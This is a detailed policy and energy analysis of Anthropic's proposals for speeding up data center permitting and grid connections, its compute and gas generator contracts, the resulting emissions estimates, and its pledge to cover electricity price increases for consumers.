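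It proposes two ways to avoid the commissions. One is to build lines that cross only federal land, which do not need the commissions' approval. The other is for the Energy Department to become a partner in the project. Section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 allows this in the regions that two federal power agencies serve, and Section 40106 of the 2021 infrastructure law gives the department similar powers. A state cannot regulate the federal government unless Congress consents, and the department's lawyers concluded in 2016 that Congress had not consented here. The department could therefore approve a line in the state's place. According to ChinaTalk's *Energy*, President Joe Biden had already told the department to use some of its partnership powers for data centers.

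The one large attempt to use Section 1222, a line of about 700 miles from Oklahoma to Tennessee, failed when the department ended the partnership in 2018, before any of it was built. The legal analysis that Anthropic relies on concerned that project. Anthropic has much shorter lines in mind, a few dozen miles within one state, which would affect fewer landowners.

States would lose their authority over these lines, and residents would lose the state commission hearings where consumer advocates can argue that a line is unnecessary or too expensive. A NEPA review would remain. Anthropic also recommends that the department publicly request proposals, which would let the department examine their effects on the public. Anthropic says federal approval could make developers, rather than ratepayers, pay for the lines. That would be a benefit, but state commissions can also charge developers, so it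 is a weak reason to take the decision away from them.

In the second part of the report, Anthropic also proposes national corridors where the department could speed up federal, state and local permits for power lines. It concedes that this would probably come too late for 2028.

### Grid connections by federal order

Utilities usually take four to six years to connect a new power plant to the grid. The application waits in a queue, the utility studies whether the plant would make the grid less reliable, and then someone has to build the necessary upgrades. Anthropic wants to cut this to two or three years. It would start with voluntary changes, such as studying more projects together, auctioning places in the queue and giving priority to customers that agree to use less power at peak times.

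If that fails, Anthropic points to two powers that could compel a utility to act. The first is the Defense Production Act, which Anthropic argues also covers grid connections. It says the president could be justified in demanding a connection for national defense if a frontier training site needed it and had no other way to get it. OpenAI later sought priority for turbines and transformers under the same act. The second is Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order temporary connections in an emergency, including one caused by a sudden rise in demand. Anthropic reads the section as requiring the secretary to renew the order every 90 days.

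Both would be hard to justify. The first depends on treating the training of a mostly commercial model as a defense need. Under the second, it would be hard to call a rise in demand "sudden" when Anthropic forecast it three years ahead, or to call a connection temporary when the site is meant to run for decades. An order also would not produce equipment, and American manufacturers take about three years to deliver a transformer.

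An order could determine who gets scarce engineers and equipment first. Other power plants and large customers in the queue might have to wait longer, and state regulators could do little beyond taking their objections to federal officials or the courts. Anthropic acknowledges that these options would be operationally and politically difficult to carry out.

### A 1 GW campus on private and federal land

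Suppose a developer wants to build a 1 GW campus with new power plants and a short power line, either on private land in a county that requires a special permit or on federal land next door. The table gives approximate times for each site, measured from the start of the project. The federal column follows Anthropic's targets. In the private column, the construction and grid connection times are Anthropic's, and the others are rough assumptions.

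| Step | Private land, rules of mid-2025 | Federal land, with Anthropic's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the land | County officials, after a hearing: 1 to 2 years | Federal lease, after competitive bids: 6 months |
| Environmental review | State and local permits, alongside zoning | NEPA, partly in advance: complete by month 12 |
| Air permit for a gas plant | State agency: about 1 year | State agency: complete by about month 18 |
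| Approval of the power line | State commission: 1 to 2 years | Energy Department: complete by month 12 |
| Construction of the data center | 18 to 24 months after approval | 18 to 24 months after approval |
| Grid connection for new plants | 4 to 6 years | 2 to 3 years |
| Campus at full power | 4 to 6 years | About 2.5 years with solar, 3.5 with gas |

Several steps run at the same time, so the slowest one determines the completion date. On private land, the buildings would be ready in two and a half to four years and would then usually wait for a grid connection. The same would happen on federal land if utilities did not connect campuses faster. Most of the difference in the bottom row therefore comes from faster grid connections, which don't depend on who owns the land. If the campus generated its own power, building on federal land might save up to a year and a half.

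The bigger advantage of federal land for a developer is certainty. A county board can refuse a project, or a new board can reverse an earlier board's approval. A federal government that wants the data center is unlikely to do either.

Anthropic calls its dates notional targets, not forecasts, and they don't account for delays in getting turbines. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote in 2025 that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, was reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

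Paducah is the best check so far, and it is going much more slowly. It was one of 16 Energy Department sites that the government offered for data centers, ABC News reports in *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). When the department listed the sites in April 2025, it hoped to have data centers running by the end of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure On Federal Lands*. The department asked for offers for Paducah that November, announced the developers in July 2026 and expects them to finish construction in 2031. That is about six years after the list was published, no faster than the times in the private column. Paducah is a former uranium plant that the government is still cleaning up, so other sites may be easier.

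### What developers would owe in return

Anthropic asks fairly little of developers, who would compete for leases and pay for their power lines. The government would lend more money for transmission lines, guarantee loans to manufacturers of grid equipment, and promise to buy some of that equipment when prices fell.

Neither of the report's two main parts contains a condition about AI safety. To get a lease or a priority connection, a developer would not have to test its models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft or publish a safety plan. The cybersecurity rules the report recommends concern imported grid equipment that might contain hidden means of access.

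Biden had attached conditions to a very similar plan six months earlier. His order of January 14, 2025, which appears in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments to lease land for frontier data centers. The leases would require a company to:

- follow security standards for the site and for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
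- sign an agreement with the federal AI Safety Institute to cooperate on evaluating the serious risks of models developed or run there
- buy enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour
- pay for the environmental reviews, the power lines and the eventual removal of the facility
- make spare computing power available to small firms on fair terms

These conditions had weaknesses. The departments could leave out any term they thought conflicted with national security or the public interest. The agreement with the institute provided for evaluations, but the order gave the institute no power to stop a dangerous model. A company that disliked the terms could build on private land instead. Even so, the order offered developers something they wanted in exchange for outside testing, and Anthropic's report proposes no such exchange.

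Anthropic published its report shortly before President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, so the order's safety and security conditions were still formally in force. The report follows the order's basic design, with data centers on Defense and Energy Department land and power from public land nearby, but doesn't mention those conditions. Anthropic had supported their aims in its March 2025 submission to the White House, which recommended government testing of models and stronger security at AI laboratories. It may have thought the new administration would ignore a proposal that tied those aims to permits.

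IFP argued that the government should tie faster access to power to security requirements. It reasoned that protecting a model against Chinese state hackers takes money and time, so a company that does it properly risks falling behind rivals that do not. If every company had to meet the same standard to get power quickly, none would lose ground by meeting it. IFP therefore proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where the government would speed up permits and help finance power for sites of at least 5 GW in return for security commitments. *Compute in America*, by Arnab Datta of IFP, summarizes the exchange as faster energy permits for companies that meet AI security standards. CFG has proposed similar zones for the European Union.

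Speed is a strong incentive to offer developers because chips cost so much more than the electricity to run them. IFP estimated that the hardware and building for one Nvidia H100 chip cost about $11,250 a year over four years, and that electricity cost only 5 percent as much. A developer would gladly pay more for power, or accept stricter rules, to avoid leaving chips idle.

IFP wanted to give developers more than Biden did and also to ask more of them. It criticized his order for doing too little about permits, ruling out gas and setting security requirements that were too weak. But IFP's own conditions mainly address the theft of models. A company could fully protect its model from theft and still release one that helps people build weapons or that escapes the company's control. IFP's zones would also do little for nearby residents, since IFP recommends federal land partly because local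 control there is limited. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* addresses those residents' concerns by proposing that data centers on federal land be required to use renewable energy and go through the full state utility process, including a study of what they cost local ratepayers.

Anthropic's test for its main proposals was whether the executive branch could carry them out without Congress. Safety conditions in leases would have passed that test, because a lease is a contract that the executive branch can write by itself. Leaving them out made it easier for both Anthropic and its less careful rivals to expand. There are reasonable arguments against such conditions. A land agency knows little about AI, and a general law would cover every developer wherever it built, though it would need Congress.

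### What the government has adopted

On July 23, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order and issued his own, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It includes several measures that Anthropic had proposed, including new categorical exclusions from NEPA, faster air and water permits, federal land for data centers that need more than 100 MW, and an instruction to the Army to consider a nationwide wetlands permit. The order sets no conditions on the safety or security of AI models. Anthropic probably had little influence on it, because the administration had begun offering federal land months earlier.

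Besides Paducah, the Energy Department has chosen developers for projects at its former Portsmouth uranium plant in Ohio and at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. The Savannah River project would have 2 GW of on-site power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). One aim of using federal land is to get past local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Federal regulators also issued rules in early 2026 meant to improve how data centers connect to the grid, Data Center Frontier reports in *Build Fast, Pay Your Way*.

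Congress made the largest change with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026. The law sets tighter deadlines for federal reviews and makes it harder to sue. The House had passed it 249 to 176, with most Democrats opposed, as Plumer and Diaz (2026) report in *Congress Passes Sweeping Bill to Speed Up Pipelines, Power Lines and Mines*. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that the time limit for lawsuits fell from five years to 150 days. Residents who learn of a project late could easily miss that deadline. St. John (2026), in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*, calls the law the most ambitious attempt in decades to speed up high-voltage lines.

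The law also requires large data centers to pay infrastructure costs, a rule that senators tightened in November, according to Roberts (2026) in *The federal permitting bill has been updated. What changed?*. States lose some of their power to challenge projects over water quality and to delay certain interstate lines. States and counties keep their power over private land, where developers build the vast majority of data centers, as Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) point out in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*.

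## The data centers and power plants Anthropic has contracted for

Anthropic began signing contracts for data centers while the government was still revising its permit rules. By October 2026 it had arranged for 15 GW of computing, according to *How AI is powered* (2026), a case study by Better Data Center Project, a group that examines where data centers get their electricity. Anthropic's 2025 estimate of 50 GW for the whole American industry allowed 10 to 12 GW for each leading developer. Its contracts now exceed that share, although some of the capacity will be abroad.

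Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. Much of this comes from its established cloud suppliers. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists up to 5 GW from Amazon and about 3.5 GW of Google's chips, which Broadcom will supply from 2027. Anthropic made the deals below with other companies.

| Deal | Who owns the assets | Who pays | Power |
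|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack data centers, November 2025 | Mostly developers and landlords | Anthropic, which announced $50 billion | "Gigawatts", with no number |
| SpaceX computing, May 2026 | SpaceX | Anthropic, at first $1.25 billion a month | Not disclosed |
| Chip financing, June 2026 | A company created for the purpose | Lenders first, then Anthropic through rent | Not disclosed |
| Theseus Infrastructure, August 2026 | Macquarie's funds and GIC | The owners first, then Anthropic through rent | Not disclosed |
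| Gas generators, reported November 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, $3.4 billion | 1.7 GW |

### From rented data centers to gas generators

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in data centers that Fluidstack, a British developer, would build to its design in Texas and New York. The first were due to open in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) describes this as the first major construction project Anthropic took on directly. A spokesperson later told The Register (*Anthropic says its datacenters won't spike your leccy bill*) that the sites were in Mitchell County, Texas, and Niagara County, New York, and that Anthropic had another in southeast Louisiana. None of the three is on federal land, so Anthropic did not need the leasing program it had asked for to build them.

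Landlords, developers and chip suppliers put up most of the money, and Anthropic repays them over time, so the word "investment" fits this arrangement only loosely. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

The SpaceX deal gave Anthropic computing power that already existed. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for part of the Colossus and Colossus II data centers. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that further deals raised the possible total to $120.5 billion by October.

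SpaceX has not disclosed how much power Anthropic's share requires. Joshi (2026) estimates in *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all* that the first Colossus site uses about 2.9 TWh a year, an average of 330 MW. A 30 MW solar plant next door will produce about 0.05 TWh a year, less than 2 percent of what the site uses.

In June, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged for a separate company to borrow about $35 billion, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the chips would go to sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Sources differ on who would cover the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt, while Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, cites a Bloomberg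 report that Google backed the loan. Both may be right, since Google has also guaranteed rent on data centers that house its chips. The loan was for chips rather than power plants, and it probably pays for about a gigawatt of them, since chips for one gigawatt cost some tens of billions of dollars.

Anthropic turned to data centers that had not yet been built through Theseus, a new company. Macquarie (2026) announced on August 10 that its funds and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, would own Theseus and supply most of the equity for each project. Theseus will find sites, mainly in the United States at first, and lease the finished data centers to Anthropic for long terms. Dina points out that the partners gave no budget, locations, power capacity or dates, so it is too early to count Theseus's projects toward Anthropic's computing capacity.

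#### The generator purchase

The generators are the only large power equipment that Anthropic is known to have bought for itself. According to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), in late September Anthropic took over an order for Caterpillar machines from OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio. OnePWR had placed the order about two years earlier but needed money to complete it. Anthropic had first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR.

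The price comes to $2,000 per kilowatt, including the right to the installation work. Anthropic was probably paying partly for OnePWR's place in the queue, since new gas equipment was scarce.

There is less evidence for this purchase than for the other deals. The Financial Times relied on one person who knew about it, both companies declined to comment, and nobody has reported where the generators will go. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reports that an adviser on the transaction did not name the buyer. But the purchase fits what Anthropic has told investors about its plans for on-site gas.

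### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised about $81 billion, more than any company had before.

Press reports gave very different totals for Anthropic's commitments. Global Data Center Hub explains that Anthropic left the total blank in the first version of its prospectus and listed several overlapping measures. Forlini reported $542 to $567 billion. On November 2, Anthropic amended the prospectus and put the total at $895.4 billion through 2045. It raised this to $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of the money is for computing and supporting infrastructure.

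Anthropic might not have to pay all of this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion was conditional or could be terminated, so about $680 billion looks firm. About half of the $900.9 billion falls before the end of 2030.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. That is more than its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate, which was about $17 billion for the quarter, or $68 billion a year. It also has salaries and other costs to pay, so it has to keep growing quickly or raise more money to pay for what it has ordered. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of outcomes, so that it can meet its obligations if demand disappoints. Some agreements may require payment even for capacity that Anthropic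 does not use.

#### Five-year chips and twenty-year power

Under Anthropic's newer approach, which it calls Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power, then construct the building and run it. Anthropic leases chips separately and installs them there. It commits to the building early and chooses most of the chips later, so it can use the best hardware available when the building is ready. By June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

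Anthropic's contracts for electricity last longer than those for chips. Its equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years, Global Data Center Hub reports, while some of its agreements for dedicated power and data centers have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise annually. Anthropic must also pay uncapped fuel costs at some sites, and has guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center operator's power contract. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic has a 20-year lease for about 401 MW at TeraWulf's Kentucky campus. TeraWulf will deliver that capacity in 2027 and 2028.

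Global Data Center Hub argues that lenders will finance power for these sites only because Anthropic has accepted such terms. That seems right, because a lender can resell chips or use them for another customer, but a gas plant next to an empty data center is worth much less. A power contract signed for today's chips will therefore still be in effect after Anthropic has replaced them three times.

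### Power supply, gas and local scrutiny in the prospectus

Heatmap's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power, ESG Backlash* (2026) quotes several passages from the prospectus in which Anthropic told investors that delays in getting energy and water could slow the opening of new data centers. Anthropic listed labor shortages, permitting delays, tariffs and financing among the threats to new power plants and lines. It also warned that it might face more scrutiny from investors and "the local communities in which we operate."

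Anthropic repeated its concerns about permits in its prospectus, where misleading investors carries legal penalties, which shows that they were more than a lobbying position. The warnings do not show how likely Anthropic thinks the problems are, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The more specific warnings concern gas. Anthropic disclosed that some planned data centers would depend on their own gas plants, and Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026), writing for the gas industry, identifies pipeline capacity as its main worry. A rough calculation suggests why the price of gas would matter less. Suppose the 1.7 GW of generators ran at 80 percent of capacity:

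- They would produce 11.9 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year.
- At about 9 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas per MWh, a reasonable figure for large engines and turbines, they would burn 107 million MMBtu.
- Each rise of $1 per MMBtu would cost Anthropic about $107 million a year.

Even a $5 rise would add just over half a billion dollars, under 1 percent of the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes in the coming year. If a pipeline could not deliver enough gas, the damage would be far greater, because a data center full of expensive chips would stand idle.

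On-site plants can also break down. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that developers elsewhere have been damaging gas turbines and calling in outside firms to repair them, because they lack staff who know how to run a power plant. Anthropic is also new to running power plants. According to Stan, none of OnePWR's staff moved to Anthropic with the generators.

### Where the electricity will come from in 2028

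Better Data Center Project traced between 5.9 and 9.6 GW of Anthropic's 15 GW to particular sites. It estimates that gas will supply 87 percent of the electricity for the U.S. sites in 2028 and coal 11 percent. About 2.5 GW will come from gas plants at the data centers. Most of these plants are simple-cycle turbines and engines, which let the heat in their exhaust escape. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make more electricity, so it emits less carbon dioxide (CO2) for the same output.

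The group puts the resulting emissions at 17 to 38 million tonnes of CO2 a year, with a middle estimate of 32 million. For comparison, all the power plants in California emitted 31 million tonnes in 2024. The new emissions would raise the American power sector's total by 1.1 to 2.5 percent.

The middle estimate is easy to reproduce:

1. 9.6 GW × 8,760 hours × 80 percent load = 67 million MWh a year
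2. 67 million MWh × 0.48 tonnes of CO2 per MWh = 32 million tonnes

Two of these inputs match the study, which gives 9.6 GW as the top of its capacity range and an emission rate of 1,033 to 1,076 pounds (0.47 to 0.49 tonnes) per MWh. The 80 percent load is an outside assumption. Better Data Center Project may not have used it, since the midpoint of the study's capacity range, 7.75 GW, would give nearly the same total at full load. The calculation still shows that the middle estimate is consistent with the group's other figures.

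The upper estimate of 38 million tonnes is unlikely for these sites. To emit that much, 9.6 GW of data centers would have to run at more than 90 percent of capacity all year, and Epoch AI considers 60 to 80 percent typical. At 60 percent, they would emit 24 million tonnes. Anthropic may run its data centers closer to capacity than most companies do, since it has more demand than it can serve, but construction delays would lower the 2028 total.

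However, the study leaves out capacity it could not match to a site. If all 15 GW ran at 80 percent load with the same fuel mix, emissions would reach about 50 million tonnes a year. Adding the generator purchase to this total could count some emissions twice, because the generators may be going to sites already in the study.

#### Marginal generators and the average grid mix

These results depend on which power plants the study assigns to Anthropic. The simplest method uses the grid's average mix. If nuclear, wind, solar and hydropower supply 40 percent of the grid's electricity, then 40 percent of any customer's electricity use counts as carbon-free.

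Better Data Center Project instead counts marginal generators, the plants that raise their output when demand rises. Wind, solar and nuclear plants usually already produce as much as they can, so when a new data center connects, a gas or coal plant burns more fuel. By this reasoning, a new customer gets no credit for clean power that others were already using, unless it pays for new clean plants. The group found no such commitment by Anthropic in the United States.

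The average method gives a somewhat lower figure. The American grid average is 767 pounds per MWh, or 0.35 tonnes, which comes to 23 million tonnes for all 9.6 GW at 80 percent load. But a grid average doesn't apply to a gas plant that supplies one data center directly. If the 2.5 GW of on-site power emits 0.5 tonnes per MWh and the other 7.1 GW emits the national average, the total is about 26 million tonnes. The group also finds that Anthropic's sites are in regions that depend heavily on coal and gas, so local averages would probably bring the total closer to 32 million.

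The average is reasonable for dividing existing pollution among customers, but the marginal method is better in principle for judging what happens because Anthropic builds a data center. Cote and Sun (2025), in *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*, write that the marginal method could fix several problems in carbon accounting, including double counting, but that researchers have studied it too little on large grids. It is also less certain for very large customers, because several gigawatts of new demand change which plants companies build as well as how much existing ones run. If utilities responded by building solar, the study's figure would be too high for later years. This is less of a concern for 2028, because little time remains to plan new plants.

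The choice of method undermines one of the study's comparisons. Better Data Center Project writes that Anthropic's emissions in 2028 could exceed those of Google, Microsoft and Meta combined in 2025. Those three companies reported a total of 33 million tonnes from purchased electricity, slightly more than the middle estimate for Anthropic, but they calculated their emissions from average grid mixes. By the same method, Anthropic's emissions would be about 17 million tonnes from purchased electricity, or 26 million including the on-site plants.

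A tracker that applied one method to eight companies in July 2026 found much smaller differences. Changemakr's *This tracker ranks AI data center leaders on emissions* reports that Anthropic scored 59 out of 100, where 100 would mean using only power from the world's cleanest grids. Amazon led with 68, Google and Meta each scored 61, OpenAI scored 56, and Musk's xAI scored only 6. The scores, which predate the generator purchase, suggest that Anthropic's power was about as dirty as its large competitors' and much cleaner than xAI's, although Anthropic now rents computing from the same Memphis data centers.

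### Anthropic's plans for cleaner power

Anthropic says on its October 2026 infrastructure policy page that it is working to broaden its energy mix with geothermal, wind, solar and newer technologies. Better Data Center Project quotes this statement and compares it with the contracts. As of November, Anthropic had disclosed renewable power commitments only in Norway and Canada.

The statement may still be true, since a company can negotiate for months before it has a contract to announce. But it contains no amount or date, so nobody can hold Anthropic to it. Worland writes that Anthropic has said little about how its reliance on gas affects the climate, and groups such as Climate Power have criticized that reliance.

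The contracts also differ from what Anthropic's *Build AI in America* led readers to expect. It suggested that solar, batteries and geothermal power might be cheapest, and its timetable had solar-powered campuses opening first. It also called for faster permits for gas plants, and Anthropic still asks for faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear projects.

Speed probably explains the difference better than a change of mind about cost. Vaughan writes in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that Anthropic has been pressing its partners to finish sooner because each server it switches on could be very profitable. A gigawatt of constant power from solar requires about four gigawatts of panels, many batteries and thousands of acres of land. The OnePWR generators were already on order and need far less space, and any extra cost of their power is small compared with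 the cost of the chips.

Other developers have made the same choice. Better Data Center Project counts 177 GW of gas plants planned nationwide for data centers' own use, and expects renewable sources to provide less than 20 percent of the energy from these dedicated projects by 2032. Faster permits would help solar and geothermal plants, but Anthropic's purchases suggest that developers in a hurry will use whatever power is available first.

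Anthropic could still use less gas later. It pays for fuel at some of the sites, so it would save money there whenever solar panels or a cleaner grid allowed the generators to run less. But the fixed payments would continue, and a 20-year agreement that starts in 2027 runs until 2047. New clean power is therefore more likely to reduce the hours these gas plants run than to close them.

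## How the pledges to protect electricity customers work

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover the electricity price increases that its data centers cause for consumers. Microsoft and OpenAI had made similar promises in January, and seven technology companies signed a White House version in March. All four pledges are voluntary. Only Anthropic's commits to estimating a data center's effect on market prices and paying for it. That is also the hardest promise to keep, because nobody can observe what prices would have been without the data center.

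### Shared grid costs and higher market prices

A data center can raise other people's bills by making the utility spend more on the grid. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* explains that regulators let utilities recover what they spend on lines and substations, plus a profit, and that utilities spread most of the cost across all their customers. Many connections to individual data centers cost between $25 million and $100 million, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills*.

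Much of the evidence comes from PJM, which runs the grid and the electricity market for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) identifies $4.3 billion of projects in seven of those states that were approved in 2024 solely to connect data centers and charged to customers in general. Utilities collect these costs over decades. If they collect about 8 percent of the total each year, the 2024 projects add roughly $340 million a year to bills, and later projects will add more.

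A data center also competes with everyone else for electricity. When demand rises, the grid usually has to draw on a more expensive plant, and that plant's cost sets the market price. Customers then pay more for the electricity they were already using. PJM also holds capacity auctions, usually three years ahead, which set what it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. If forecast demand rises and few new plants are on offer, PJM pays more to old plants as well as new ones.

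These auctions have become expensive. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports an estimate by Joseph Bowring, head of the independent firm that monitors PJM's market. He attributed to data centers $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions. The $6.3 billion comes to about $94 a year for each person PJM serves, although businesses will pay much of it and data centers will pay some.

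New supply has been small compared with the growth in demand. PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by about 5,250 MW before its December 2025 auction, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of that, PJM (2025) reported. New plants and upgrades provided only 774 MW in that auction and 525 MW in the next, according to Power Magazine. The July auction ended at the highest price federal regulators allow and still left the region 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to PJM (2026).

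SemiAnalysis attributes the region's higher bills mainly to PJM's auction design and modeling rather than to data centers. In *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), it estimates that modeling errors alone cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations could be largely right, since either better auction rules or less demand from data centers might have kept prices down.

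Market prices may matter more than grid costs elsewhere too. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled the effect of completing 371 announced projects in Texas, totaling 38.9 GW, by 2030. With 2023 weather, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase, and grid upgrades caused the rest. The model covers only May to October, and developers will probably not complete every project. Still, it suggests that most of a company's effect on household bills could remain even if the company paid for all the grid upgrades it needs.

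### Studies that find small or opposite effects

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), the best study of past prices, found that doubling a state's data center capacity between 2015 and 2024 reduced residential electricity rates by about 3.5 percent. The lead author works at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from utilities.

Simply comparing states could be misleading, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and his coauthors therefore used the federal government's 1947 plan for interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow the interstates, and data centers tend to be built near the cables. They argue that, after accounting for population and economic output, the plan should be related to today's electricity prices only through data centers.

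The size of the effect is uncertain. Plausible values range from 1.4 to 12.1 percent, the estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large, and a test based on year-to-year changes found no effect. A cautious reading is that data centers did not raise residential rates on average before 2025.

Rates can fall when a new customer joins because much of a bill pays for equipment that costs the same however much electricity flows through it. The new customer pays a share of those fixed costs, which leaves less for everyone else. If utilities can also add plants that are cheaper than their existing ones, the average cost of power falls too. Semafor's *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers’ energy prices* (2026) notes that lower property taxes sometimes offset residents' higher bills.

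This result does not conflict with the evidence from PJM. The study's data end in 2024, before PJM customers began paying the higher capacity charges in June 2025, and its argument holds only where companies can build new supply at reasonable cost. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the effect. They also warn that if a utility builds for data centers that never arrive, it would have to spread the cost over its remaining customers.

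### What Anthropic promised

On February 11, 2026, Anthropic pledged to pay for 100 percent of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including any share that other customers would normally bear. This is the clearest part of its pledge, and it goes well beyond the usual rules. In the Texas model, grid upgrades for data centers would cost $2.7 billion a year, but data centers would pay only about $0.8 billion of that, because Texas divides such costs among all customers according to their demand at summer peaks.

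Two details could weaken Anthropic's pledge. It covers upgrades "needed to interconnect", which may or may not include strengthening lines a hundred miles away. Anthropic will also pay through its monthly electricity charges, so the utility may have to spend the money first and recover it over many years. If Anthropic closed a site early, other customers might have to pay the rest unless the contract required Anthropic to keep paying. The pledge doesn't mention early closure.

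Anthropic's promise about new power plants is weaker. The company says it "will work to" bring enough new generation online to match its data centers' needs, but it sets no deadline and does not define "match". Solar power might count if it matched a data center's use over a year, even if it fell short at night. President Biden's 2025 order on federal land had required an hour-by-hour match.

Where new power plants are not yet running, Anthropic will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and will cover the increase. This commitment matters most in the next few years, because a data center usually takes less time to build than its power supply.

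Anthropic also said it was investing in systems that reduce its data centers' power use when demand peaks. If a 1 GW data center reliably switched off at every peak, PJM could buy about 1 GW less capacity. That would save around $119 million a year at the July auction price of $325 per megawatt per day, as reported in OPIS's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*. But Anthropic did not commit to a size or number of cuts, and each hour of idle chips would cost it money.

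All of these promises apply to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's own use, such as the Fluidstack sites in Texas and New York. Where Anthropic leases capacity in existing data centers, it says only that it is "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. The promises therefore don't cover the SpaceX sites in Memphis. They may also not cover much of the capacity Anthropic gets from Amazon, up to 5 GW of the 15 GW it has arranged, but the wording is unclear about sites that Amazon owns but built with Anthropic in mind.

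### The cost of covering a price increase

Suppose Anthropic opens a 1 GW data center in a region where customers use 60 GW on average, and the wholesale price rises by $1 per megawatt-hour (MWh).

- Customers use 60 GW × 8,760 hours = 525.6 million MWh a year, so they pay about $526 million more.
- The data center, running at 80 percent of capacity, uses 7.0 million MWh. At $50 per MWh, it pays about $350 million for its electricity.

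To cover the increase, Anthropic would have to pay its own electricity bill plus another one and a half times that amount. A very small change in price adds up to a large sum because everyone in the region pays it.

A rise of $1 is plausible. Zhou and colleagues found that adding 5 GW of demand in Texas, where existing demand ranges from 35 to 85 GW, raised the average price by $4.10 to $4.60 per MWh, or a little under $1 for each gigawatt, even after the model added new plants and lines. The cost to customers would be lower where utilities own their power plants or have bought electricity at fixed prices, since market prices then affect only part of the bill.

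Anthropic could probably afford it, though measuring the effect is harder. If the chips for a gigawatt cost $30 billion and last five years, they cost $6 billion a year, and $526 million would add less than 10% to that.

The estimate requires a judgment about what the price would have been without the data center. Reasonable experts could disagree about nearly every part of that judgment. Anthropic might argue that another developer would have taken the same grid connection, in which case its effect is zero. An expert who assumes that no one builds new power plants will find a price increase, while one who allows ten years for construction may find a decrease, as Watten and his coauthors did.

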